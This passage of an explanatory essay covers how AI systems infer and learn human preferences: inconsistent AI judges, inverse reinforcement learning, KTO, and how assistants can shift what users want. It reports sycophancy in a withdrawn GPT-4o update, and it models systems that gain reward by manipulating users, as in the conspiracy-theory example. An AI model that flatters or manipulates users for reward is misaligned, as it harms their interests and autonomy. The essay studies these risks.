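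Missing small differences may explain some of the stability of separate scoring, but probably not all of it. The judges gave equally good answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. In a further test, an assertive answer that broke the formatting instructions competed with a plain one that followed them. The judges reliably favoured the plain answer when they scored the two separately, but the assertive tone misled them in many of the direct comparisons.

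AI judges also break the other requirements that people break. Tripathi and colleagues found cycles in the preferences of two Llama models in 8% and 11% of cases. They also tested whether changing a third answer could reverse the order of two others, as with the decoy headphones. They had the models rank three answers, then replaced one. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 11% of cases when the replaced answer came last, and in 14% to 17% when it came first.

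Wu tested 15 AI judges by calmly telling them that they had picked the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, because they could look back at their earlier text. The others accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu had the judges first give only their choice, without reasons they could look back at, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%, though six models still caught nearly every error. Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When Wu told the judges that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Ordinary judging involves no such pressure, and newer models may behave differently.

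AI judges therefore have the same problem, and developers often validate them by how well they agree with people, whose ratings may also be unstable. Their main advantage is that asking them the same question repeatedly is inexpensive. A developer can present every pair in both orders and in several wordings, and set aside the verdicts that change.

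## Whether a machine can recover what people want from what they choose

If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high, its owner can subtract two. Similarly, a developer who knew exactly how people's choices depart from what they want could correct for the difference and learn their preferences. Researchers study this problem as inverse reinforcement learning, which uses someone's behaviour to infer a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the highest score.

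### Allowing for temptation

Most methods of inferring preferences from choices assume that people choose well apart from random error, as the Bradley-Terry formula does. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) also allows for present bias and false beliefs. In its main example, a simulated person called Alice walks across a grid of streets to find lunch. She can eat at a vegetarian café or at either of two branches of a doughnut shop. She heads for the café but stops at the doughnut branch just before it, although the other branch was closer to where she started.

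Alice would have gone to the closer branch if she had wanted doughnuts all along, and she would have kept walking if she had simply wanted the café. An observer who allows only for random error has to conclude that she is very erratic.

Present bias gives a better explanation. Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, which is related to the beta-delta model. The simplest form of hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + d. Suppose Alice gets a value of 6 from a doughnut as soon as she arrives, and 11 from a healthy lunch one step after she arrives. The closer doughnut branch is three steps from her starting point, the other branch is four and the café is five.

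- At the start, the closest doughnut is worth 6/4 = 1.50 to her and the lunch is worth 11/7 = 1.57, so she heads for the café.
- Three steps later, she is one step from the second branch. The doughnut is now worth 6/2 = 3.00 and the lunch 11/4 = 2.75, so she turns off.

With these distances, Alice takes this route only if the lunch is worth between 10.5 and 12. If it were worth less, she would go straight to the closer doughnut branch, and if it were worth more, she would walk past the second branch. So her lapse shows quite precisely how she values the two meals. Someone who foresaw the temptation might take a longer route to the café that avoids the second branch.

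To work backwards from a route, a computer considers many possible people, each with their own tastes, beliefs, present bias and tendency to make random errors. Bayes' rule then gives

P(person | route) ∝ P(route | person) × P(person)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". In one test, the simulated person ate doughnuts on two trips out of three, but the model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency concluded that they preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as a random error.

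Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges, because a simulated person has no real wants to check it against. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to support the model much. People tended to explain the choice by temptation when they knew the person had accurate beliefs and had chosen the café before. Without that information, they more often suggested the person did not know about the closer branch or liked the second one more.

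The model also needs a definition of "prefers". Evans and colleagues compare the total value of each meal without discounting, so a person who would always turn off for a doughnut can still count as preferring the café. Like O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run standard, this definition gives the person's plans priority over their actions. We cannot tell from the person's choices alone that this priority is right.

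### Why a biased person can be easier to read

A known bias can even help a machine infer what a person wants. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) gave a simulated driver merging into traffic one of four reward functions, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward function, so a robot watching could learn almost nothing about which one the driver had. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead merged normally if speed mattered little, but left the road to overtake if it mattered a lot.

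Converted into probabilities, the published scores mean that the robot typically gave the driver's true reward function a probability of about 50% when the driver planned three steps ahead, 44% with five steps and 25% with seven. The last figure is no better than guessing among the four.

Random error can help in the same way. Someone who never makes mistakes and prefers tea to coffee will choose tea every time, whether she likes it slightly more or much more. If she sometimes errs, and errs less often when more is at stake, the share of times she chooses tea shows how strong her preference is. The Bradley-Terry model depends on this relationship when it converts those shares into differences in score.

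Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of bias in small random environments. For seven of them, a person with the bias at some strength had wants that were easier to infer than those of a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory, with loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity to larger rewards.

These results require the robot to model the right kind of bias. When it modelled a biased person as someone who only made random errors, its conclusions about what she wanted could be worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial estimate. For example, if someone takes a small reward because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to notice a larger one, such a robot will infer that she values the small reward almost as much as the larger one. In many of the simulations, the right kind of bias and a rough estimate of its strength were enough.

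Even that may be difficult with real people, since a person's present bias or loss aversion in one task can be a poor predictor of the same bias in another. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody can observe a real person's reward function directly to check the answer.

Biases can also change as a person learns. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who chooses badly at first and improves over time. It proves that some methods can recover such a person's reward function with guaranteed accuracy, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

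### The same choices with opposite wants

All these methods start with an assumption about how people turn wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without one. They describe a person by two things, a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever process turns her wants into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour:

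p(R) = behaviour

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Suppose someone drinks tea every morning and never touches the coffee beside it. At least three descriptions fit:

- She wants tea and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to avoid tea and reliably does the opposite of what would serve her.
- She wants nothing, and drinks tea out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer does not help. It is also unsafe for an assistant to pursue just one of the reward functions that fit her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the assistant could not rule out a mistake at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

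When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who chooses tea because she wants it from one who wants to avoid tea and perversely chooses it.

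They also argue that the three crude descriptions are simpler than a realistic one. A realistic description of a shopper who is swayed by an arbitrary number has to specify how much the number sways her, and why it affects her offer for chocolate more than her offer for wine. This part of the argument is informal, because nobody has a complete realistic description to measure the length of.

People infer what others want every day, and often agree, so the theorem does not show that the task is hopeless. They can do this because they share assumptions, such as that people usually try to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A developer can easily add one that rules out a person always acting against her own goals, but it is harder to choose one that decides between several ordinary explanations.

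### A bias to correct or a dislike to respect

Suppose someone refuses an even chance of winning £150 or losing £100, which would leave her £25 better off on average. An AI system that manages her money has watched her accept and refuse many bets. It predicts her choices perfectly by giving losses 1.955 times as much weight as gains. The bet then scores

0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 1.955 × 100 = −22.75

which explains why she refuses. But 1.955 could be the product of two quantities, how much worse losses really are for her and how much she exaggerates this when she chooses.

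| Explanation | Real weight on losses | Exaggeration when choosing | What the bet is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal is entirely a mistake | 1 | 1.955 | +25 |
| She dislikes losses but exaggerates | 1.4 | about 1.4 | +5 |
| The refusal reflects what she wants | 1.955 | 1 | −22.75 |
| She underestimates how bad losses are | 3.91 | 0.5 | −120.50 |

All four explanations predict the same choice for every bet of this kind, so more records of her betting will not distinguish them. If either of the first two is correct, the system would help her by taking the bet for her. If the third is correct, it should refuse the bet, and if the fourth is correct, it should also talk her out of some of the bets she accepts. Economists face the same problem in preference purification.

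Different assumptions would settle the matter in different ways:

- If what counts is how she feels afterwards, someone could measure her feelings after wins and losses. Kermer and colleagues' finding that people expect small losses to affect them more than they do favours the first two rows.
- If what counts is what she would choose with accurate information, the system could tell her how other people felt after losing and offer the bet again.
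- If what counts is the rule she endorses, it could show her the likely total from a hundred such bets and ask whether she wants to judge them one at a time.

These tests could give conflicting results. She might recover from a loss within minutes and still say, even when fully informed, that she does not want to gamble. Someone would have to decide which test to follow before the system could use any of them.

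Evidence about how a person reaches decisions could also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob, who is playing confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from her cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer who could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour could tell which she wanted. With a human brain, the observer would first have to know which activity represents the cards, which represents Bob, and which represents a want rather than a belief.

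### A training method modelled on prospect theory

Some developers have put a model of human bias directly into training. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a language model on answers that people have marked as good or bad. Unlike RLHF, it does not need comparisons between two answers, so it can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that products collect.

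For each answer, the method calculates how much more likely the model has become to give it since training began:

r = ln(probability now / probability at the start)

It compares r with a reference point z, which is roughly the average of r over the answers the model now tends to give. The value of an answer is then

v = λ_good × σ(b(r − z)) if people marked it as good

v = λ_bad × σ(b(z − r)) if people marked it as bad

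Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and b controls how quickly the value levels off. Training minimises the average of λ − v, using the λ that matches each answer's label.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of an answer, so r is ln 2, or 0.69. If z is 0.19, the answer is 0.5 above the reference point. With b and both lambdas set to 1, its value is 0.62 if people marked it as good and 0.38 if they marked it as bad. The corresponding penalties are 0.38 and 0.62. Training reduces the penalty, so it will tend to make the answer even more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

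The curve resembles the one in prospect theory, since it has a reference point and flattens in both directions. But by default the method includes no loss aversion, because both lambdas are 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training usually worked best when good answers carried between 1 and 1.5 times as much total weight as bad ones. They suggest that giving bad answers more total weight may work better when the main aim is to avoid harm, such as toxic answers.

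KTO therefore does not correct for people's loss aversion or, by default, accommodate it. Correcting for it would require knowing how much people exaggerate when they mark an answer as bad, which KTO does not estimate. A developer could accommodate it by raising λ_bad, which would make the model avoid more bad answers but also miss some good ones. However, the "gains" and "losses" in the formula are changes in the probability of an answer, which users never see, so a lambda of 2.25 estimated from bets about money is no reason to use 2.25 in KTO.

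Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without a reward model. KTO matched or beat DPO for models with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. In one comparison on school-level maths problems, the KTO model scored 53.5% and the DPO model 40%. Replacing KTO's curve with a straight line cut the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%.

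This success is weak evidence that the formula captures how people value answers, because a curve that flattens out also limits the damage from a few bad labels. If people have marked an answer as good but the model has become very unlikely to give it, the label may be wrong, and KTO largely ignores such cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, KTO may fail to learn from correct labels on difficult examples.

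The KTO paper also proves a result about contradictory labels. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. With a common setting, DPO can still leave the model more likely to give B if, before training, it was more than about 58 times as likely to give B as A. KTO with equal lambdas moves the model towards A. This is an improvement if the minority made mistakes, but the minority may simply want something else.

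### Changing people's answers to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take the opposite approach and try to make people's answers fit the model's assumptions. Their participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The participants then compared short clips of the vehicle's path.

People could compare clips by adding up the points scored in each, or by judging how good the decisions were. Suppose two clips each show three moves. In the first, the vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from its destination and scores −2. In the second, it drives towards the destination and scores −3. The first clip has more points, but it leaves the vehicle six moves further from the destination, which is worth 50 points. A reward model built on the assumption that people add up points will learn the wrong rewards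 from someone who judges decisions.

The researchers tried to move people towards one rule or the other by showing them the relevant number, teaching them to calculate it, or changing the question. The question was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the first rule and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the second.

| Method | People per group | Shift towards adding up points | Shift towards judging decisions |
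|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach the rule | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Change the question | 9 | Small | Too small to rule out chance |

Displaying the number is not practical, because it requires knowing the reward function that the ratings are supposed to reveal. Teaching can work without that knowledge if people learn the rule in one game and then apply it in another. When the researchers tested this with a spaceship game, people who had learned to add up points kept doing so, but training in judging decisions had no measurable effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a new game tired people out. Untrained people also judged decisions fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

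Reward models trained on the altered answers generally did better, including those for the spaceship game. But teaching people to add up points in the original game made the learned rewards worse, so making people's answers fit the preference model more closely does not guarantee a better result. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question worded to make people consider where a path would probably lead instead moved them significantly towards judging the quality of decisions.

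In all these experiments, the researchers had told people how many points everything was worth. The training changed how people reported a goal they already had, and the researchers could check whether a reward model had recovered that goal. Nobody gives raters point values when they compare two answers about grief or politics. On the construction view, teaching raters a rule for comparing the answers could create the preference that the developer then measures.

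A rater's answers also depend on what she believes about the system she is training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people pairs of clips of a self-driving car, one faster and one more cautious. Some had first watched the car drive well, and others had watched it drift across lanes and crash. Those who had seen it crash favoured the cautious clips more. The difference between these two groups of 46 was small but statistically significant. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

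The information view explains this well. A person who wants to arrive quickly and safely has good reason to prefer that a crash-prone car drive cautiously. A reward model that ignores her beliefs about the car will underestimate how much she cares about speed. If the car later improves, it may still drive more slowly than she would like.

Dandekar and colleagues tested how a rater's mistaken beliefs about an agent affect its performance, using a simulation where the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. An agent that never moved at random scored an average of 7.92 when the simulated rater knew this, but only 3.47 when the rater thought it moved at random half the time. Showing raters how the system behaves could reduce the problem, but choosing unrepresentative clips would manipulate their answers.

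### What people click on and what they would choose later

Once a product is in use, a company learns about its users mostly from what they do in the moment, such as how long they watch and which answers they rate highly. Present-biased users may later regret some of what they did. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan study this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. The company wants to make its users better off but can observe only how much they use the product.

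In a simplified version, a user opens a video app for one video that is worth 5 to her. Further videos are worth nothing, and every video takes time she values at 1. After each video, she keeps watching on impulse with probability p, so she watches 1/(1 − p) videos on average.

| Chance that impulse keeps her watching | Average videos watched | Value of the session to her |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
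| 75% | 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 − 10 = −5 |

As the company makes the app harder to put down, she watches more and gains less. In the last row, her considered self would rather delete the app, so her use could rise steadily and then drop to zero. But longer sessions are not always a bad sign. If four videos were each worth 5 to her and she stopped after the fourth, the session would be worth 16. The company would record four videos, the same as the average in the second row.

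Records of film rentals suggest that people do have such conflicts. In 2009, Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman found that customers of an online DVD service took longer to return documentaries and other worthy films than films they watched purely for fun. Customers seem to have ordered the worthy films meaning to watch them, then kept putting them off. An algorithm that learned only from what they ordered would recommend different films from one that learned from what they watched first.

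A company can also ask people what they want. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for its users with the latest posts from the accounts they followed. The ranking amplified angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but it might also have shown people fewer views they disagreed with. Stated preferences can also mislead, since people may say they want what they think they ought to want. Still, the difference between what the engagement ranking selected and what users said they wanted shows that a platform cannot treat engagement as a neutral record of what its users value.

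OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

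OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

This is a plausible example of feedback that reflects what people like at the time, since praise is pleasant to read and any harm may appear only after someone has acted on bad advice. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The people who complained may also have been different people from those who clicked thumbs-up, with different tastes, so perhaps nobody changed their mind. A developer could test this by asking the same users to rate the same answers again a week later. If their ratings fell, the developer would still have to decide whether to train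 on the earlier ratings or the later ones.

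## What AI systems should aim at if preferences shift

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both requests are clear, and Alice understands what she is asking for each time.

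Researchers and developers have proposed four targets for an assistant whose user's preferences shift. It could measure Alice's preferences more carefully and follow them, aim at what she would endorse on reflection, follow agreed norms for assistants, or limit how much it changes what she wants. Economists' welfare criteria for conflicting choices are also relevant, but an assistant that talks to Alice every day can change her preferences while trying to serve them.

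### Measuring preferences better

Most technical work keeps preferences as the target. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most left values undefined and relied on preferences instead. They gathered the papers by following citations to four influential ones, including the two that introduced the RLHF methods described earlier, so their sample probably leans towards work on preferences.

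The case for this approach is that it leaves the decision with the user. If people's answers are unreliable, a developer can repeat questions, vary the wording, accept "no view" as an answer and give people time to think. Alice's assistant could ask about her diet before and after meals, and describe the same order both as "dinner" and as "a break from your plan". If her answers agree, there is little doubt about what she prefers. If she has no view, the assistant can show her several options without recommending one.

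In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the use of a single score to represent preferences, but they think it can work for tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, because people usually know how they want to trade cost against quality or time against comfort.

When a person gives two clear but conflicting answers, better measurement can't settle which one the assistant should follow. Carroll and colleagues assume that the developer already knows what a person would want in every state of mind she could reach. Even then, the developer has to decide which state of mind should count. If the construction view is right about the choice in question, giving the person time to think may also create the preference it is supposed to uncover.

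Defenders can reply that few requests are like Alice's. Someone who asks for a train time is unlikely to object later to being told it. When careful questions reveal a conflict, the assistant can describe it and let the user decide. That works well for a single purchase, but it doesn't help much with Alice, because she will answer either while she is planning her diet or while she wants fast food.

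### What a person would endorse on reflection

Some developers already want their models to look beyond immediate requests. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, which includes considering "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests". It accepts people's reliance on Claude if they "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it herself, but if she has said that she wants to improve her programming, an explanation may serve her better.

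OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The February 2025 version allows a model to push back politely when a request "runs counter to the user's best interests". According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI has revised it substantially since 2024, partly because it has learned more about users' preferences. Both documents describe intentions, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to them.

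This target accounts for cases where people regard their own choices as mistakes. Many people revise their choices when they see that those choices break a rule they accept. OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update suggests that a developer can err by giving too much weight to what users like at the time.

But Alice can't consult her future self when she asks for fast food, so the model has to predict what she would endorse on reflection. Its prediction will depend partly on what its developer taught it about a good life. If reflection could lead her to more than one reasonable answer, there may be no single answer to predict.

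An assistant could also influence Alice's reflection. In a second version of the example, Carroll and colleagues suppose that the developer trained her assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about health produces more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well, so Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. If someone then asks her to reflect, she will approve of what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified at the start.

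One could defend the approach by using reflection only to rule things out. Most people would object to manipulation whatever else they want, so an assistant can avoid it without working out their ideal lives. Anthropic similarly tells Claude to draw on "humanity’s accumulated wisdom" about being good for someone. On its account, people commonly regard flattery and manipulation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. It also asks Claude to respect users' decisions about their own lives. With Alice, the assistant might mention her plan once and then place the order she asked for. However, it would then be relying mainly on shared standards of good behaviour and only slightly on Alice's own reflection.

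### Norms that fit the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make such standards the target. They identify four common assumptions about preferences and reject each of them:

- People roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people make systematic errors, build preferences out of reasons and values, and sometimes hold values that have no common measure.
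- Rational agents maximise expected utility. In their view, rationality does not require this, and the theory gives no way to tell whether a preference is acceptable in the first place.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences. They object that this leaves its behaviour undetermined when her preferences change or conflict.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences. But most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, and their enjoyment doesn't settle whether it should do so.

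"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that each AI system should follow norms suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. It argues that RLHF already works somewhat like this. A rater who marks an answer as more helpful or truthful is usually judging how well it meets a standard. Her rating is then evidence about that standard, and developers are wrong to describe it as her preference.

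For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant does not claim to be sure what someone wants, or assume that her preferences at work also apply at home. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them and leaves the choice to her. It considers the values behind her request and lets them change without manipulating them. It also takes other people's interests into account.

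Norms like those of human professions are an attractive aim for AI systems because they could stay fixed while a user's preferences change. An accountant, for example, can serve a client whose plans change every month, because the duty to explain risks and keep honest records does not depend on those plans.

People have to agree on the norms, but their agreement may also depend on how the question is worded. Most members of a panel might agree that an assistant should "respect what users decide to eat" and that it should "help users keep their commitments". The two norms conflict when Alice, who has committed to eating healthily, asks for fast food. The panel could vote on which takes priority, but whoever describes her case can emphasize either her freedom or her health.

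A defender can reply that a panel has remedies a single user rarely has. Its members can compare both wordings, hear from people who would bear the consequences, and change the norm if it works badly. They also decide in advance, before an immediate desire such as hunger can affect the choice. People may also hold to general rules more firmly than to particular choices, although the evidence comes from studies of gambles and is mixed.

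Researchers could test how much a norm depends on framing by giving separate panels the same cases in different words. If the panels adopted the same norm after discussion, framing would be less of a worry. Even with a well-supported norm, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept, an assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences to help her, so their approach also needs good ways to measure preferences.

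### When changing a user scores better than serving her

Carroll and colleagues show mathematically how an AI system can gain by changing what people want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function stays fixed. In their model, called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, the reward function depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, he values being left alone at 10 and seeing them at −100. If he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next day, and then values seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original state.

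Suppose the system adds up Bob's own ratings on each of three days:

- Leaving him alone scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30.
- Showing him conspiracies every day scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

Over H days, leaving Bob alone scores 10H and influencing him scores 100H − 200, so the second policy scores higher whenever H is at least 3, even though Bob hated it at first. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible sets of preferences. If the average reward after a permanent change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change, because the later gains eventually outweigh the initial loss.

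The best policy depends on whose ratings count:

| Whose ratings count on all three days | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is on each day | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |

Carroll and colleagues roughly match these rows to existing methods. A recommender system that learns from clicks is like the first row, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time. A system trained on a reward model learned once at the beginning may be like the second. They compare RLHF for language models to the third, because raters judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. Training can therefore reward flattery and misplaced confidence.

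Using Bob's original preferences is less safe than it may look. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would try to keep him one. Serving people's original preferences can also push them away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and he becomes a poet but dislikes the life every day.

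Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem either. If the system planned only one or two days ahead, it would leave Bob alone. But a system that considers only the next click may choose misleading headlines, because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for the case of Diana, who is tired, scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to urge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the encouragement and wants it even on days when she is tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but encourage Diana. No rule based only on the numbers can do both, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

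Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a more cautious rule. It allows a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as having no system. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other policy improves on for every version. The original Bob objects to conspiracy theories and the tired Diana objects to encouragement, so in both cases the system must do nothing, which protects Bob but makes Diana's trainer useless.

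### Evidence that AI systems change minds

The example shows that an incentive to influence people can exist, but its numbers are invented. Experiments give a better idea of what current systems can do. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Training models to persuade increased their effect on people's opinions by up to 51%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

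Personal information can help a model persuade. In another 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of cases where persuasiveness differed. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage over people.

Researchers in both studies told the models to persuade, so the results show what the models can do, not what happens in ordinary use. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary use in 2025, in two experiments with 1,604 people. After receiving flattering AI responses about a personal conflict, people were more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering responses more highly and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who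 trained on those ratings would reward the model for the change it had caused, much as in Bob's case.

A system can influence people without arguing with them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the mix of posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed in their own posts, though only very slightly. In another experiment, people who stopped using Facebook before the 2018 American election followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

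Most of this evidence concerns opinions and moods. Someone who changes her opinion about a tax may prefer a different policy while still caring about the same things, so these experiments don't show that AI systems alter people's deeper values. Showing that would take much longer studies.

### Limits on changing people

Kanwal and Tran think AI systems will inevitably influence preferences, and that developers should govern this influence instead of trying to eliminate it. They suggest five limits:

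- A system should not set a person's immediate wants against her longer-term commitments and values.
- She should not look back at the end and wish that things had gone differently.
- The system should not shift her preferences too far or too fast.
- It should not increase the factual errors on which her preferences depend.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

To apply the third limit, a developer compares the person's expected preferences with what they would have been under some baseline, such as not using the system. If Δₜ is the gap at time t, the rule is

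Δₜ ≤ δ at every time t, and Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … ≤ B

where δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time and B is the total allowed. Suppose a reader's interest in long articles would stay at 60 out of 100 without a news app, but falls to 57, 52 and 45 over three weeks with it. The gaps are 3, 8 and 15, which add up to 26. If δ is 10 and B is 30, the app stays within the total but breaks the weekly limit in the third week.

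The formula can count a lasting benefit as more influence than a short-lived harm. A course that permanently raised her interest by 4 points would total 32 points over eight weeks and break the rule, while an app that lowered it by 9 points for three weeks would total only 27. Kanwal and Tran allow for a different baseline in education, such as what a human tutor would have achieved, which could fix this case.

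The limit on factual errors helps distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Conspiracy theories usually give people false beliefs, but a trainer can encourage exercise without saying anything untrue. The numbers in Carroll and colleagues' example don't include this information. The second limit would not protect Bob by itself, because by the end he approves of what happened to him.

Each limit requires a judgement that can't be derived mathematically. Someone has to choose the baseline, the size of B and the standard for a factual error. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing people with how they would have been without the system works badly when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. In such cases, leaving those preferences as they are may be worse than changing them.

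Proponents of explicit limits reply that developers already make such judgements when they choose what to train a system to maximise, and that explicit limits let others examine and dispute them. They would also ask less of systems with little influence. A calculator doesn't need a model of its user's values, but a companion app that remembers years of conversations might. The first point is a good argument for writing the limits down, though a company could still write down bad ones. The company would also need to measure people's preferences accurately over months or years to know whether it was keeping to its limits.

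### Where the four positions disagree

The first disagreement is about whether people have a reflective preference to find. To test this, researchers could recruit people in Alice's position and randomly assign them to start with either the health argument or the case for enjoying food, and to think it over either alone or with an AI system. If similar shares of each group ended up wanting the assistant to refuse, that would suggest that reflection does more than repeat whichever argument came first. If each group followed its starting point, an assistant could not aim at Alice's reflective preference on this question without choosing how she should reflect. Even if the shares were similar, individuals could have moved in opposite directions, so the researchers would need to repeat the exercise with the same people in a different order.

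A second disagreement is about who may correct a user. Alice gave her assistant permission to refuse, but most users have not. A developer could let people choose in advance whether the assistant should comply, remind them of their plan first, or refuse for a day. It could then randomly assign willing users to these settings and compare their health and opinion of the assistant months later. This would show which setting people tend to regret, but it wouldn't justify a company imposing the best-performing setting on someone who rejects it. Sugden would leave the choice of setting to the user, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would look to norms that the people affected had agreed on.

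The positions also differ on whether influence can be neutral. OpenAI encourages its models to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". That is a reasonable aim, but an answer without an agenda can still affect people, because it has to put one consideration first and leave others out. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning people to one of several assistants designed to be balanced, or to no assistant, and asking about their opinions in a separate survey months later, using more than one wording. If the groups' opinions matched, the assistants would be close to neutral on those topics. If two of the assistants moved people in different directions, a developer could not release either one without influencing its users, and would have to justify the direction it chose.
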